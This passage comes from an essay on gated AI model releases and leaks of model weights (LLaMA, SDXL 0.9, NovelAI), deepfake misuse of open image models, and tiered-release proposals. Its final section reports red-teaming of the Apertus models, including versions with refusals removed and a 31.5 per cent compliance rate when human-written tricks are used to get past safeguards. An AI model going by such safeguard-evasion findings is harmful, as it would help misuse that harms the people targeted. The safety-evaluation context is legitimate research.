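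NovelAI later published the weights itself for research and personal use, describing the model as its "oldest anime model". The licence file in *nai-anime-v1-full* dates from 20 August, most likely 2024. By then the company had newer models to sell, so giving away the old one probably cost it little.

### LLaMA

Meta's LLaMA is the closest match to SDXL 0.9. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta granted access case by case to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, under a non-commercial licence meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". On 3 March 2023, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* noted that this was only a week after Meta began taking requests.

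In *Loose Lips*, Al-Sibai concluded that someone with early access had probably leaked the model, but this was a guess based on who had the files. Meta did not deny the leak and told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which could mean that an approved researcher shared the weights or that someone got approval under false pretences.

Meta responded more forcefully than Stability AI later did. Hugging Face's published takedown notices include one from Meta dated 6 March, three days after the torrent appeared. Two weeks later Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl. Meta's representative had reviewed a sample of the forks and alleged that all or most of them also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

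By contrast, Stability AI opened its official download to everyone about three days after SDXL 0.9 leaked. Hugging Face's list of notices includes some from Stability AI in October 2022 and May 2024 but none in 2023. The company may still have made less formal requests, since a Hugging Face staff member told one uploader that Stability AI had reported their SDXL files.

LLaMA also attracted more political attention. In June 2023 the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Meta how it had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that the model was freely available. Stability AI opened gated access to SDXL 0.9 the same month, so it had a recent and prominent warning that approved downloads could leak.

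Meta released its next model, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023 under a licence open to any person or organisation that can legally consent, not only researchers (Meta, 2023). It is unclear whether the LLaMA leak influenced that decision. Meta had less to lose by releasing Llama 2 after losing control of LLaMA, but competition and LLaMA's popularity could also explain the change.

| Model | Who could get the weights | How the weights got out | Time from leak to general release |
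|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Just over 1,000 researchers | Reportedly through 4chan; source unknown | About 5 days |
| NovelAI's image model | Nobody outside the company | Security breach | Almost 2 years, probably |
| LLaMA | Researchers and others whom Meta approved | Torrent on 4chan; source unknown | 4.5 months (Llama 2) |
| SDXL 0.9 | Researchers whom Stability AI approved | Torrent; source unknown | About 20 days (SDXL 1.0) |

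SDXL 0.9 leaked in much the same way as LLaMA. In both cases the developer approved individual applicants and gave them an ordinary file, and a torrent appeared within two weeks. The main difference is that Stability AI had already promised an open release within weeks, so it lost less exclusivity. These cases cannot show how often restricted research releases leak, because those that never leak get little press coverage.

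### How much harm early access could have done

The SDXL 0.9 leak made the weights public about 20 days before SDXL 1.0 came out, and 12 days before the release date Stability AI was then planning. Its effect may have been smaller than those figures suggest, because anyone could get the model from the official page from 9 July, so the torrent was the only easy source for about three days. But if Stability AI relaxed its rules because of the leak, all 20 days of early access resulted from it.

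During that time, the leaked weights let people remove the filters from a model that produced better pictures than its predecessors, and train it on new subjects, including real people. Anyone could already use SDXL 0.9 on Clipdrop, but Stability AI controlled that service. People could also run Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1 at home without a filter, but the results were worse.

There is no known documented case of anyone using SDXL 0.9 to cause harm. This is only modest reassurance, because the developer has no record of pictures made on home computers. It is also hard to tell from a picture alone whether 0.9 made it, partly because SDXL 1.0 later used the same image decoder by default.

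Misuse of open image models in general is much better documented. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a summary by the German cybersecurity institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes a study of thousands of models that anyone could download from Hugging Face and Civitai. The researchers examined the models' names, descriptions and tags to find those adapted to imitate real people. Their data included 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer family of image models from Black Forest Labs.

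Of the deepfake models identified, 96 per cent targeted women. Many showed signs of being intended for non-consensual sexual images, which the hosting sites' rules forbade. LoRAs made the models cheap and quick to produce.

Names and tags show what an uploader advertises but not how many pictures people made or whom they harmed. The study would also miss models that people kept private or gave innocent names. Even so, the 96 per cent figure is strong evidence about who bears the risk from publicly shared deepfake models.

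None of this harm can be attributed to the SDXL 0.9 leak. Flux is a different company's model, and the first Stable Diffusion had been openly available since August 2022. From 26 July 2023, anyone making a deepfake add-on for SDXL could legally obtain version 1.0, although the harmful use itself might be restricted. Even an add-on made specifically for 0.9 would not prove that its maker used a leaked copy, because Stability AI was by then giving the model to everyone who asked. Blaming the leak would require an example from July 2023 whose maker used the torrent and could not have done the same with an older model.

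### The case for and against gates

Meta defended restricting access to LLaMA even after the model leaked, telling Vice that its strategy allowed it to "balance responsibility and openness". Restricting access can give a developer time to find problems before a general release. It also gives the developer a list of users who have agreed to its terms.

These benefits were limited for SDXL 0.9. Outside researchers needed the weights to test fine-tuning, and their feedback could have improved SDXL 1.0. But much of the testing that decided the final version took place on Discord, where nobody needed a copy of the model. The list of users and the agreed terms were of little use after the leak, because nothing in the file showed whose copy had leaked.

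The main objection to restricted release is that one leak ends the developer's exclusive control, however carefully everyone else behaves. If a developer approves 1,000 people, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With 50 people it is about 5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the risk grows with the number of people approved, so access broad enough to be useful for research is hard to keep secure.

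Requiring approval also puts people who follow the rules at a disadvantage. Some applicants waited a week or more for Stability AI's approval, while anyone willing to break the rules could download the torrent in less than a day. This is unfair to the applicants and delays the research that restricted access was supposed to support.

Several proposals try to keep the benefits of restricting access by doing so more selectively. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for tiered release, in which a developer opens a model only as far as it can show is safe. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeded a set danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download its weights. The proposal is based on medical databases such as UK Biobank, where approved users must also meet security standards.

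Requiring applicants to meet security standards is stricter than what Stability AI did. The SDXL 0.9 form did not ask how the applicant would keep the weights safe. Security standards would make accidental leaks and theft less likely, but they would do less to stop a researcher who wanted to share the weights.

Özcan and colleagues therefore also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers experiment with a model on a controlled system without getting the weights. A sandbox would have prevented approved researchers from copying SDXL 0.9, though a security breach like NovelAI's would still have been possible. Researchers would also have to depend on the developer for computing power and for permission to run particular experiments. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that such systems need continuing investment and monitoring. That expense would have been hard to justify for a model that Stability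 AI planned to give away within weeks.

Tiered release also needs some agreement between developers. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic flagged a possible risk that its closed model Opus 4 could help people make weapons of mass destruction, while the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released a model that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not directly measure weapons risk, but the example shows how one company's caution can lose much of its value when another publishes a similar model. For this reason, they want government safety institutes to develop common thresholds and tests. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly.

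Their main concern is general-purpose AI that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But a fairly ordinary image model can already make deepfakes, so a threshold based on advanced capabilities might let through image models that people use to harass others. A useful test would have to measure how easily someone could adapt an image model to depict a real person, and whether the model made this easier than those already available.

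### Gates on openly licensed models

Some developers now put gates on models they do not intend to keep exclusive. Apertus 1.5 is a pair of language models from a Swiss project led by the universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. The models can interpret images and sound but produce only text. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) states that the weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and redistribution. People who download them from Hugging Face must still pass through a gate that records their acceptance of a use policy.

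The Apertus licence allows people to pass on the weights, so doing so is not a leak. The gate instead records who accepted the policy and gives the project a way to send them updates. Stability AI could have used such a channel to announce the repaired image decoder in SDXL 1.0. The channel does not reach people who get the weights from someone else, and nobody has to install an update.

Stability AI's form had a similar effect after it returned on about 11 July 2023. For roughly two days before that, anyone could download SDXL 0.9 without applying. The form kept nobody out, but it recorded who had agreed to the terms.

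Because the Apertus gate does not stop people from copying or modifying the weights, the project did its main safety checks before release. Xu and colleagues made versions of the models that no longer tended to refuse harmful requests. They tested how useful these versions would be for purposes such as making weapons or abusing children, and gave outside evaluators access to them. Each release candidate had to pass a manual review before it could go out.

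The results suggest why the team did not rely on refusals. In a standard safety test, the smaller model complied with 1.3 per cent of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5 per cent of those that used human-written tricks to get around its safeguards. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' limited ability to help is the main defence against malicious use, rather than their training to refuse.
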